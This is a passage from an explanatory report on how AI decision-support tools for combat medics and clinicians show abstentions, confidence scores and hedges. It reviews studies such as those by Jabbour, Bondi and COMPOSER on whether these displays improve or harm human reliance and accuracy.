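A higher cut-off usually lowers both coverage and the error rate. In this invented example, an algorithm assesses 100 casualties and gets 15 wrong. The last column assumes that the medic follows every answer she sees and correctly assesses 70% of the casualties whose answers are withheld.

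| Cut-off | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Error rate | Correct decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 | 15% | 85 |
| 70% | 85 | 9 | 11% | 86.5 |
| 80% | 70 | 5 | 7% | 86 |
| 90% | 50 | 2 | 4% | 83 |

The strictest cut-off gives the most reliable answers but the fewest correct decisions. It hides 13 wrong answers and 37 right ones, and the medic then has to decide half the cases without help.

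The best cut-off in the table follows from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the whole field to this work. In plain terms, the rule is to abstain when answering would do more expected harm than abstaining. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost d. If the algorithm's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the algorithm should abstain when

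1 − q > d

In the example, the medic is wrong in 30% of the cases left to her, so the algorithm should hide only answers with less than a 70% chance of being right. Answers that score between 70% and 80% are right 11 times in 15 (about 73%), slightly more often than she is, so hiding them leads to fewer correct decisions.

Bondi and colleagues built a system with a much better trade-off. Their model scored photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by how likely each was to contain an animal. The system abstained when a score fell between two cut-offs, which they chose to give the best combined accuracy while limiting the number of photographs that people had to check. It abstained on 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on 97.8% of those it answered, and would have been right on only 57.7% of the others. Developers of bleeding software can't expect to limit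 doubtful cases to 1% of patients, because two in three patients in the APPRAISE-HRI validation got the middle level.

### Missing signals, unfamiliar patients and close calls

An algorithm may abstain because signals are missing, for example when the cuff has slipped or a sensor came off as someone lifted the casualty. The medic can often fix this by refitting the equipment. APPRAISE-HRI checks that it has enough reliable readings before it rates a casualty.

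Refitting the cuff won't help if the algorithm abstains because the casualty is unlike the patients in its training data. A model can also be very confident about such a patient, so a cut-off on its confidence score may not catch these cases. Developers need a separate check for unfamiliar patients.

COMPOSER, software that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), has such a check, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021). The software keeps one set of records from patients who had sepsis and another from patients who did not. For each new hourly record, it measures how poorly the record matches each set, then counts the stored records that match their own set at least as poorly. If these make up 5% or less of each set, the software labels the case "indeterminate" and gives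 no risk score. This also uses conformal prediction, but to test whether the patient resembles past patients rather than to list possible answers.

The third reason for abstaining is that the risk lies close to the threshold for acting, which can happen even when the signals are good and the patient is ordinary. Suppose again that a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a needless evacuation, which puts the threshold at 10%. If an abstention does half as much harm as a needless evacuation, then by Chow's reasoning the software should abstain at every risk between about 6% and 50%. In the APPRAISE-HRI validation data, that range would include the average risk at both Level II (7%) and Level III (41%), so the app would give a rating only for the patients at lowest risk.

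The case for withholding is weakest here. A well-founded 10% is useful because the medic could combine it with other evidence, such as a tense abdomen or an account of the blast. Hiding it would leave her with less information about the casualties she finds hardest to judge.

### The test by Jabbour and colleagues

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of selective prediction by simulation. They take past cases that clinicians and an algorithm judged separately, then use the algorithm's answer where it would have given one and the clinicians' answer everywhere else. The invented example used the same method. The method assumes that clinicians who are told the algorithm has abstained decide as they would have without an algorithm.

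In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine U.S. states, using vignettes of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

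Each clinician first judged three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions for six more cases, and 134 to see the predictions with some hidden. Each prediction was a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that the condition was likely. The screen replaced each hidden score with the message "the model defers to you" and still showed the scores for the patient's other conditions. Three of the six cases contained at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for hiding.

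Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose by hand which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and, to imitate an imperfect mechanism, a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden total. They then compared how clinicians judged the conditions these predictions covered without AI, with the mostly wrong predictions shown, and with them hidden.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
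|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53%* | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44%* | 21% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55%* | 41% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from "No AI". The figures come from a revised analysis. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern, with 66%, 56% and 64% for correct diagnoses.

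Hiding the wrong predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, as supporters of selective prediction would expect, and brought needless treatments back to their original level. But it did not reduce missed treatments. When patients had the condition, clinicians failed to treat them about as often after seeing the message "the model defers to you" as after seeing a score that wrongly marked the condition as unlikely.

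The evidence that missed treatments rose is weaker than the evidence that wrong predictions reduced accuracy. Under abstention, diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome that Jabbour and colleagues registered in advance, recovered, and the 7-point rise in missed diagnoses was not significant. Because everyone judged cases without AI first, tiredness or haste later in the survey could have contributed to the missed treatments. Random assignment guards against this only in the comparison between the group that saw all the predictions and the group that had some hidden.

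Clinicians with shorter training had more to gain from having wrong predictions hidden. Wrong predictions cut diagnostic accuracy by 23 points (21 in the earlier version) among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 6 among physicians. When the predictions were hidden, the first group regained 14 of the 23 points, but it missed 10 points more treatments than it had without AI, and physicians missed 11 points more. A medic also has shorter training than a physician, so hiding wrong outputs might help her a good deal and still leave her more likely to miss a bleed than she would be without AI.

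### Why silence may look like "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. On most screens, no warning means nothing is wrong. False diagnoses fell from 28% without AI to 21%, which fits this explanation, since clinicians who took the message as "no" would diagnose fewer conditions whether or not the patient had them. But that fall could be due to chance, and needless treatments did not fall.

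The researchers had tried to prevent this interpretation. At the start of the survey, clinicians in the abstention group could not continue until they chose the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But they may not have remembered it five cases later.

Another possible reason is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician may think mostly about pneumonia. Similarly, if three casualties have ratings and a fourth has none, any high ratings may draw a medic's attention away from the fourth.

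Experience with decision-support software may also matter. Under abstention, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in their practice, and by only 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't test the difference statistically. Missed diagnoses showed a much smaller gap, rising by 8 points among clinicians without experience and 5 among those with it.

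These mistakes could be fatal for a bleeding casualty. Suppose the app abstains on one of the two quiet men because his cuff gives no usable reading. If the medic takes the blank screen to mean "probably not bleeding", she will leave him for later, just as she would have if the app had wrongly rated him Level I. But a blank screen can be a warning sign. The cuff may have failed because he is bleeding, since very low blood pressure is hard to measure automatically.

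In other tools, a blank can be mildly reassuring. COMPOSER labelled about 8% of hourly records from patients with sepsis as indeterminate, compared with about 20% from patients without it. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so a nurse would be right to treat "indeterminate" as some evidence against sepsis. Developers could calculate the same ratio for a bleeding app, so that medics would know whether a blank should raise or lower their estimate.

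### Limits of the study

No real mechanism could choose what to hide as well as one that uses the known diagnoses. A deployed tool would hide more correct predictions and let some wrong ones through. These might do extra harm, because a clinician who has learned that the tool hides doubtful predictions may trust every prediction it shows. Jabbour and colleagues could not measure this, since their mechanism hid every wrong prediction. They found that hiding some predictions didn't stop clinicians from using the rest. On conditions with accurate predictions, correct treatment decisions rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the abstention group.

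Unlike the medic, the clinicians were also under no time pressure and had no patient in danger. They were taking an online survey, which typically took about 20 minutes. When the algorithm abstained, they could not order a test or examine the patient again. A medic can, so she might do better than they did if she has time for this, or worse if she doesn't.

### The wildlife study

An earlier experiment found that a model's abstaining made people more accurate. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people recruited online 80 of the Serengeti photographs on which their model had abstained, chosen so that the model would have been right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

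People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message marked the photograph as difficult, so people looked more carefully. They did not record viewing times, which would have helped test this. The clinicians in the abstention condition also rated their cases as harder, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI, but their accuracy did not rise above its original level.

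The experiment also supports hiding a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a warning. The reported averages imply that people who saw both the prediction and the deferral message were right about 59% of the time, roughly 3 percentage points lower than for those who saw only the message. Predictions without a warning raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Photographs that were hard for people tended to be hard for the model too, so people were least able to resist the model's answer when it was wrong.

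The two studies are compatible. Bondi and colleagues withheld the system's only answer, whereas the clinicians in the other study saw scores for some conditions and not for others, which may have made the missing ones seem less likely. APPRAISE-HRI gives each casualty a single rating, so in that respect it resembles the wildlife system. But the wildlife results describe overall accuracy and don't show whether the message made people miss more animals, and missed cases are the error that matters most when assessing bleeding. Bondi and colleagues also doubt that their findings would hold for other data or for people with more expertise.

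### A sepsis tool that abstains

COMPOSER is the best-documented case of an abstaining tool in clinical use. In tests on recorded data, Shashikumar and colleagues found that it gave 77–85% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. The two models differed in more than the ability to abstain, so abstention may explain only part of that reduction. Abstaining seldom hid a patient with sepsis completely, since in the typical group of patients only about 1% of those with sepsis had every relevant hour labelled indeterminate. But COMPOSER reassesses patients every hour, and a medic who must choose now which patients to put in a vehicle can't wait for a later reading.

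The hospital system at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared patients with sepsis treated before and after that date, 6,217 in total. In the five months after the tool was introduced, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, while their statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the tool. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths.

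The result shows that a tool that can abstain can be part of a successful programme. It does not show that abstaining helped, because no group used COMPOSER with that option switched off. Nurses got an alert when the risk score passed a threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no separate message for indeterminate cases. If there was none, nurses would have seen no alert either for a patient at low risk or for one the software could not assess. That would encourage the same interpretation that may have misled the clinicians in the vignette study. Shashikumar and colleagues had already admitted that it was "not readily obvious" how users should treat indeterminate cases differently from low scores.

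*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that a 2025 version of the tool still rejects unfamiliar cases. But when a risk score falls in a range where predictions are especially uncertain, it uses a language model to assess 19 possible conditions instead of abstaining. These include sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism.

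### What to show in place of the rating

Shashikumar and colleagues propose sorting indeterminate cases by cause and attaching a recommendation to each, such as ordering more blood tests. They have not tested this. For a bleeding app, the messages might look like this:

| Situation | Message | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signal | "No blood-pressure reading. Bleeding NOT ruled out." | Refit the cuff and feel for a pulse at the wrist |
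| Unfamiliar patient | "Outside tested range. Bleeding NOT ruled out." | Examine the chest, abdomen and pelvis without waiting for the app |
| Risk near the threshold | "Close to evacuation line", with the score | Look for new evidence and read the screen again in five minutes |

These messages address the most likely misreading as the medic makes the decision, which a knowledge check at the start of a survey can't do. They also give the medic an alternative to moving on to the next casualty. But nobody has shown that clinicians who see such wording miss fewer patients than those who see "the model defers to you". Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the vignette study with different messages, and then by giving medics simulated casualties to examine.

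Training is another untested remedy. Jabbour and colleagues think formal instruction might teach clinicians to keep considering a condition after the model abstains. Missed treatments rose only slightly among experienced users, which gives some reason for hope. Training for medics could include bleeding casualties on whom the app abstains and reveal the outcome afterwards.

A medical service could also set a default for blanks, for example by requiring medics to treat an unrated casualty as Level II until they have examined him. The rule would prevent medics from treating a blank as a low rating, even if they thought it meant one. It would require an examination for each abstention, so a service would need to know how often the app abstains on real casualties before adopting it.

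## Whether displayed confidence helps clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones

If the phone displays its doubtful ratings instead of hiding them, the medic has to filter them herself. Advocates of percentages and advocates of coloured levels both assume that a sign of doubt will make her examine the casualty more closely and reject more of the wrong ratings in particular.

Sceptics think a high confidence score makes people follow an output more and a low score makes them follow it less, about equally whether the output is right or wrong. On this view, a medic who sees "60% confident" would reject some wrong ratings and about the same share of right ones. Testing this requires measuring how often people follow right outputs and how often they follow wrong ones, with and without the score, because total accuracy doesn't separate the two.

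The chemical-plant experiments support displaying confidence, because the three-stage display helped students tell true alerts from false ones. But the stages were very informative, and the students had almost nothing else to judge by. An app's confidence may track its errors far less closely.

### What the clinician can add

In an early test outside medicine, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an algorithm that displayed its confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) recount in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that participants accepted high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall. They struggled with the same cases as the algorithm, so when a low score led them to reject its answer, their own answer was often a guess too.

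In a hypothetical example, an algorithm assesses 100 casualties and gets 75 right. It reports high confidence for 70 outputs, of which 60 are right, and low confidence for the other 30, of which 15 are right. The confidence score is useful in principle because half of the low-confidence outputs are wrong, compared with one in seven of the high-confidence ones.

Suppose the medic follows every high-confidence output and uses her own judgement for the other 30 casualties. She will be correct in 60 cases plus however many of the 30 she judges correctly. If she is right about 70% of them, her total is 81, compared with 75 if she followed every output. If they are as hard for her as for the algorithm and she gets half of them right, her total is 75, so the score has not helped her even though she used it as its designers intended.

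A confidence score helps only if the clinician is more accurate than the algorithm on cases where the algorithm's confidence is low, a condition researchers call complementarity. Chow's rule uses the same comparison to determine when software should abstain, but here the clinician makes the decision.

The medic is more likely than a person guessing incomes to add something to the algorithm's rating, because she can feel the casualty's abdomen and ask what hit him. But some casualties are hard for both the medic and the algorithm to assess. A fit soldier bleeding slowly into his pelvis may have nearly normal vital signs and a soft abdomen, so her examination will add little to an uncertain rating.

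### Percentages and counts in skin-cancer screening

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of displaying confidence to 50 laypeople. After a short lesson on the warning signs of skin cancer, each person judged 15 photographs as benign or cancerous, saw an algorithm's answer and judged again. The algorithm was right in 12 of the 15 cases. One group saw only its answer. The other groups also saw a raw confidence score, a calibrated score, or the calibrated score expressed as counts. For example, of 100 similar samples, the algorithm would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would actually be benign.

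Only people who saw counts responded to the algorithm's confidence. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was high. Among people who saw percentages, the confidence level made no detectable difference, whether or not it was calibrated. However, the raw and calibrated scores differed by only 8 points on average, so this was a weak test of the effect of calibration.

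Counts also kept people from becoming more confident in their mistakes. When the algorithm agreed with a person's wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by 13 points with no score and by 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the counts. This could matter for the medic, who has more reason to keep examining the casualty if she stays unsure.

But there was no sign that any format reduced overreliance on wrong advice. When people had the right answer and then saw a wrong one, they switched to it in 44% of cases without a score, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with the counts. These figures come from only 86 decisions, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

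The algorithm's three errors help explain why. Its raw confidence averaged 88%. It was 94% confident when it called a cancer benign, but 86% of participants had classified that photograph correctly before they saw its answer. It was 82% confident in its second error, and 74% of participants had been right. Its confidence was low, at 64%, only for the third error, and 88% of participants had made the same mistake. The lowest score therefore went to the error that people were least able to correct. Three errors are too few to establish a rule, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran into the same problem, and here the algorithm also made confident errors.

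Participants also accepted a warning more readily than reassurance. When the algorithm disagreed with their first answer, those who had answered "benign" were more likely to switch than those who had answered "cancer". A medic who fears missing a bleed may likewise follow "high risk" more readily than "low risk", regardless of the confidence displayed.

### What clinicians did with confidence scores

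The most direct clinical test is a breast-cancer study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). In it, 28 U.S. professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then did four rounds of ten with an algorithm that was about 81% accurate. The first of these rounds showed only the algorithm's answer. The second added its probability for each of the three diagnoses, and later rounds also showed the location of the suspected tumour.

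The researchers counted a top probability of 90% or more as high confidence and anything lower as low confidence, then compared both with the round without scores. When scores were low, participants' agreement with the algorithm fell by 0.19 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.16, and they took longer over each image. When scores were high, agreement and trust each rose by about 0.1, which could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless report in the abstract that high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance that reduced accuracy.

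The evidence for lower accuracy is doubtful. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by a statistically significant 1.5 percentage points with high confidence scores (p = 0.020) and by a non-significant 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675). If these figures are correct, the estimate for low scores was about thirty times less precise than the one for high scores. In the study's results for trust, agreement and time, the two estimates are about equally precise. Swapping the two p-values, or the two effects, would remove the discrepancy, so the table may contain an error. It is therefore unclear whether the drop of about 9 points occurred with high scores or low ones.

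A large fall in accuracy when scores were high would suggest that clinicians stopped checking. If the large fall came when scores were low, it might only reflect the difficulty of the images, because the algorithm's confidence tends to be low on images that clinicians also find hard. The study can't rule this out, since it did not show the same images with and without scores. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. Rezaeian and colleagues don't report separately how often participants followed right and wrong outputs, so "overreliance" is their interpretation of a fall in total accuracy. The drop in agreement with the algorithm when scores were low is the firmest result, and both sides of the dispute would predict it.

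Some clinical studies don't measure decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians review outlines of infected tissue that software had drawn on 30 spinal scans. For half the scans, a heat map marked where the software was uncertain. The maps raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened the review.

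The overall average for trust can't show whether the maps worked as intended. The researchers deliberately included ten scans with poor outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with good ones, and trust should have risen for the good outlines and fallen for the poor ones. The shorter reviews are also ambiguous, because physicians may have gone straight to the doubtful edges or may have checked less. In the scans with obvious failures, the maps flagged the faulty region 80% of the time, which is good evidence about the maps but not about what physicians did with them.

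Anaesthetists have used a comparable display, the Hypotension Prediction Index, on real patients. It scores from 0 to 100 how likely a patient's blood pressure is to drop in the next few minutes of surgery, and triggers an alarm when the score is high. The score shows risk rather than confidence, but as with a confidence score, clinicians may or may not act on it. In a 2020 trial with 214 patients, Maheshwari and colleagues found that clinicians gave no treatment after about half of the alerts, and that patients had as much low blood pressure as those treated without the index. The smaller HYPE trial (Wijnberge and colleagues, 2020, 60 patients) found much less low blood pressure in the group with the index. Both trials combined the alarm with a treatment protocol, so neither isolates the effect of the display.

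In bedside trials like these, researchers also have trouble telling right alarms from wrong ones. If an anaesthetist treats the patient after an alarm and the blood pressure stays normal, the treatment may have prevented a drop, or the alarm may have been wrong. Ignored alarms are easier to judge afterwards, but clinicians don't ignore alarms at random, so those alarms may not be representative of the rest.

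### Doubt expressed in words

Software can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 laypeople eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but").

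| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and significantly raised accuracy, in the statistical sense. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, participants were no more accurate than those without AI, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

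In the experiment, the researchers placed hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Any effect shows how people respond to expressed doubt alone. In the first-person group, participants followed 92% of the right answers without a hedge and 89% with one. They followed 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge and 48% with one. The hedge therefore seems to have made participants less likely to follow wrong answers, by 8 percentage points, and right answers, by 3.

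This difference may not mean that people became better at spotting errors. The hedge cut the odds of following right answers and the odds of following wrong answers by almost the same proportion, about 30% each, and the same cut in odds lowers a rate near 100% by fewer percentage points than a rate near 50%. The analysis was exploratory, and there were too few data to show whether the hedge affected one more than the other.

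Hedging might have a selective effect by prompting people to check answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. A search can turn up evidence that the answer was right or wrong, which the hedge itself couldn't provide. The medic could similarly take a second blood-pressure reading or feel the abdomen.

Hedging also improved accuracy partly because the AI was so often wrong. If the same drops of 3 and 8 points applied to an algorithm that was right in 80 of 100 cases, hedging every answer would lose about 2.4 correct decisions and gain about 1.7. Random hedging would reduce accuracy once the algorithm was right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who puts "please verify" on every output could therefore make clinicians' decisions slightly worse.

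Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges carry information. In their task, a person who can't see the board tells an AI which puzzle pieces to place. The researchers showed 210 laypeople recordings of these exchanges and asked whether they would accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

| Message about the move | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
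|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

In the third row, the researchers used the known answers to decide where to put the hedges, much as Jabbour and colleagues chose by hand which predictions to hide. People then rejected many more wrong moves and only a few more right ones, as advocates of displayed confidence hope. In the fourth row, the same wording appeared whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a cut-off. On these moves, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Acceptance fell by 19 points for right moves and 7 points for wrong ones, so people were worse at telling them apart than they were without hedges.

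People responded well to hedges that were in the right places, so their response to hedging was not the main obstacle. However, no real tool can place hedges that accurately, and these participants were reading recordings instead of working with the AI. Designers can also learn from the second row, where an exact description of the piece, with no expression of doubt, cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. This worked because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. On the medic's phone, the closest equivalent is a reading such as "84/66", which she can check.

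### When the algorithm or its scores are poor

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 laypeople classify blurred pictures of objects such as bears, boats and chairs, with help from an algorithm that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some participants saw only the algorithm's top answer. Others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded in darker green for higher confidence.

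Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best algorithm, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Showing confidence also made people more likely to change their answers after seeing the worst algorithm's advice and less likely after seeing the best one's.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration misled people, because the least accurate algorithm also had the scores that matched its accuracy least well, but they could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shading also showed people the algorithm's second and third choices, so the display differed in more than confidence. Still, a medical service can't assume that adding a confidence score is harmless. If an app is used with patients or sensors it was not built for, its accuracy and calibration may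 both get worse, and the score could then make medics rely more on a less reliable app.

An experiment on identifying plants and animals looks more encouraging. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 laypeople to identify 32 pictures from six possible labels ranked by an AI. Half of the participants also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label. This information raised accuracy from 52% to 57%, while participants' confidence in their answers barely changed, from 56% to 58%. People who didn't see the probabilities were therefore slightly overconfident, while the confidence of those who did nearly matched their accuracy.

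The gain in accuracy does not show that participants detected the AI's errors. The AI's first choice was right for 59% of the pictures, so participants in both groups would have done better by accepting it every time. Before they saw the AI's suggestions, they had identified only 36% correctly. Accuracy could have risen simply because the probabilities led them to pick the top label more often. Subramanian and colleagues don't report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, so better error detection could also explain the gain.

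*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for right and wrong advice. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test with AI advice that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it in 62.5% of the cases where it was right, and reached the correct answer in 27.5% of the cases where it was wrong. When a confidence percentage was shown for each option, the figures were 55% and 35%. The loss on right advice and the gain on wrong advice nearly cancelled out, leaving total accuracy at 47%, compared with 48.5% without percentages. The medical students in Wuhan responded the same way when percentages appeared beside two recommended drugs.

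Another of the experiments suggests that the scores separated good advice from bad to some extent, but that people relied too little on the AI when its top percentage was well ahead of the next one. The 20 people who saw percentages got 60.5% of the abstract visual puzzles right, about the same as the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that taking the AI's choice when it had such a lead, and the person's choice otherwise, would have got 69.5% right. They worked out this rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

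### Whether more detail helps

A single score may be too crude if only part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 laypeople, who answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw every word shaded by how uncertain the model was when generating it.

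| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82% | 47% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 56% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 51% |
| Shading on each word | 88% | 58% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or widened the gap in agreement between right and wrong AI answers. Shading on each word increased agreement overall, whether the AI was right or wrong. The other differences may be due to chance, because Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of the AI's correctness varied with the display. They calibrated the scores for the reasoning steps but did not select answers for the quality of the model's scores, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which are often overconfident. The experiment therefore does not show what effect accurate scores could have.

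The diagram also led people to check less, which matters more for the medic. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without any uncertainty display, and they clicked on fewer of the answer's links. One participant said the AI tool seemed to summarise all the key information. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw a short hedge searched more. A detailed account of uncertainty may make people feel that someone has already checked the answer. If a bleeding app showed separate scores for the cuff, the heart rate and the trend, a medic might study the phone when she should be examining the patient.

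### The design that would settle the dispute

The table below lists the results most relevant to the dispute. Arrows point from the comparison display to the display with the cue.

| Who | Task | Cue | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 breast-cancer professionals | Ultrasound images | Probabilities | Not reported | Not reported |
| 50 laypeople | Skin photographs | Counts | Not reported | 44% → 57%, among people who began with the right answer |
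| 92 of 404 laypeople | Medical questions | First-person hedges, placed at random | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| 192 laypeople | Medical questions | One score for the answer | 82% → 77% | 47% → 56% |
| 210 laypeople | Puzzle moves | Hedges placed on wrong moves | 79% → 74% | 57% → 36% |
| 210 laypeople | Puzzle moves | Hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 79% → 60% | 57% → 50% |
| 80 laypeople | Logic questions | Percentages | 63% → 55% | Corrected in 28% → 35% |

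Only one row shows a clearly selective effect, and in that study the researchers knew the answers when they placed the hedges. The only row about clinicians has no figures for right and wrong outputs. Results from laypeople may also be a poor guide to clinicians, because how well a person and an algorithm complement each other depends on what the person knows, and most of these participants knew little about the task.

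A decisive experiment would use medics and simulated casualties whose true condition the researchers know, which avoids the problem in the blood-pressure trials. Each medic would record a judgement before and after seeing the phone. The researchers would randomly assign medics to see ratings alone, ratings with the app's real confidence scores, or ratings with the same scores shuffled among the casualties. All three groups would assess the same casualties, so that the difficulty of a case could not be mistaken for an effect of a low confidence score.

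The key comparison is between right and wrong ratings that carry the same score. Real scores will make medics follow wrong ratings somewhat less often even if medics obey the scores mechanically, because wrong ratings get low scores more often than right ones do. If doubt also makes medics examine casualties more usefully, then among ratings marked "60%" they should reject wrong ones much more often than right ones, by a wider gap than without scores. If scores only change how much medics rely on the ratings, the gap should stay about the same. Shuffling the scores would show how much medics respond to a meaningless number. Letting only half of the medics touch the casualties would show whether any benefit depends on being able to gather new evidence.

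Such an experiment needs many wrong ratings. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often medics follow wrong ratings, researchers would need about 390 decisions on such ratings for each display. If every medic assessed 20 casualties and the app was wrong about five of them, each display would require nearly 80 medics, and more after accounting for the tendency of one medic's decisions to resemble each other. In the breast-cancer study, the round without scores would have included only about 53 decisions on wrong outputs if the algorithm made errors at its usual rate.

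## What time pressure and sleep loss change

Few participants in these experiments had to hurry, and none were kept awake beforehand. The medic may be both rushed and exhausted, and designers disagree about how this affects her use of the screen. Some expect hurried, tired people to follow whatever it shows, and share the FDA's view that urgency worsens automation bias. They want as few cues as possible, ideally one word tied to one action. Others expect trained clinicians to decide early, from the first few facts, and then use the screen as a check. They worry more that the medic will ignore a correct warning, and think a single word gives her little reason to change her mind.

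Much of this dispute depends on whether the advice arrives before or after the clinician has formed a view of her own.

### Trauma clinicians against the clock

The most direct evidence comes from Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They designed a display to help the doctors who lead trauma teams at a children's hospital decide whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

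They first asked physicians what they wanted to see. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 wanted a recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive it, and 15 wanted the patient information that the model used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. In interviews with nine emergency physicians, some found probabilities and risk levels hard to interpret on their own. One said that "medium risk" would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" A medic could ask the same about Level II in APPRAISE-HRI. But the physicians also wanted to be free to overrule a recommendation, and they worried about the legal consequences if the hospital's records showed that they had.

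Mastrianni and colleagues then built two displays. The first, an information synthesis, organised the patient's findings as they came in and flagged the abnormal ones, but made no recommendations. The second added a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment once all the findings were in.

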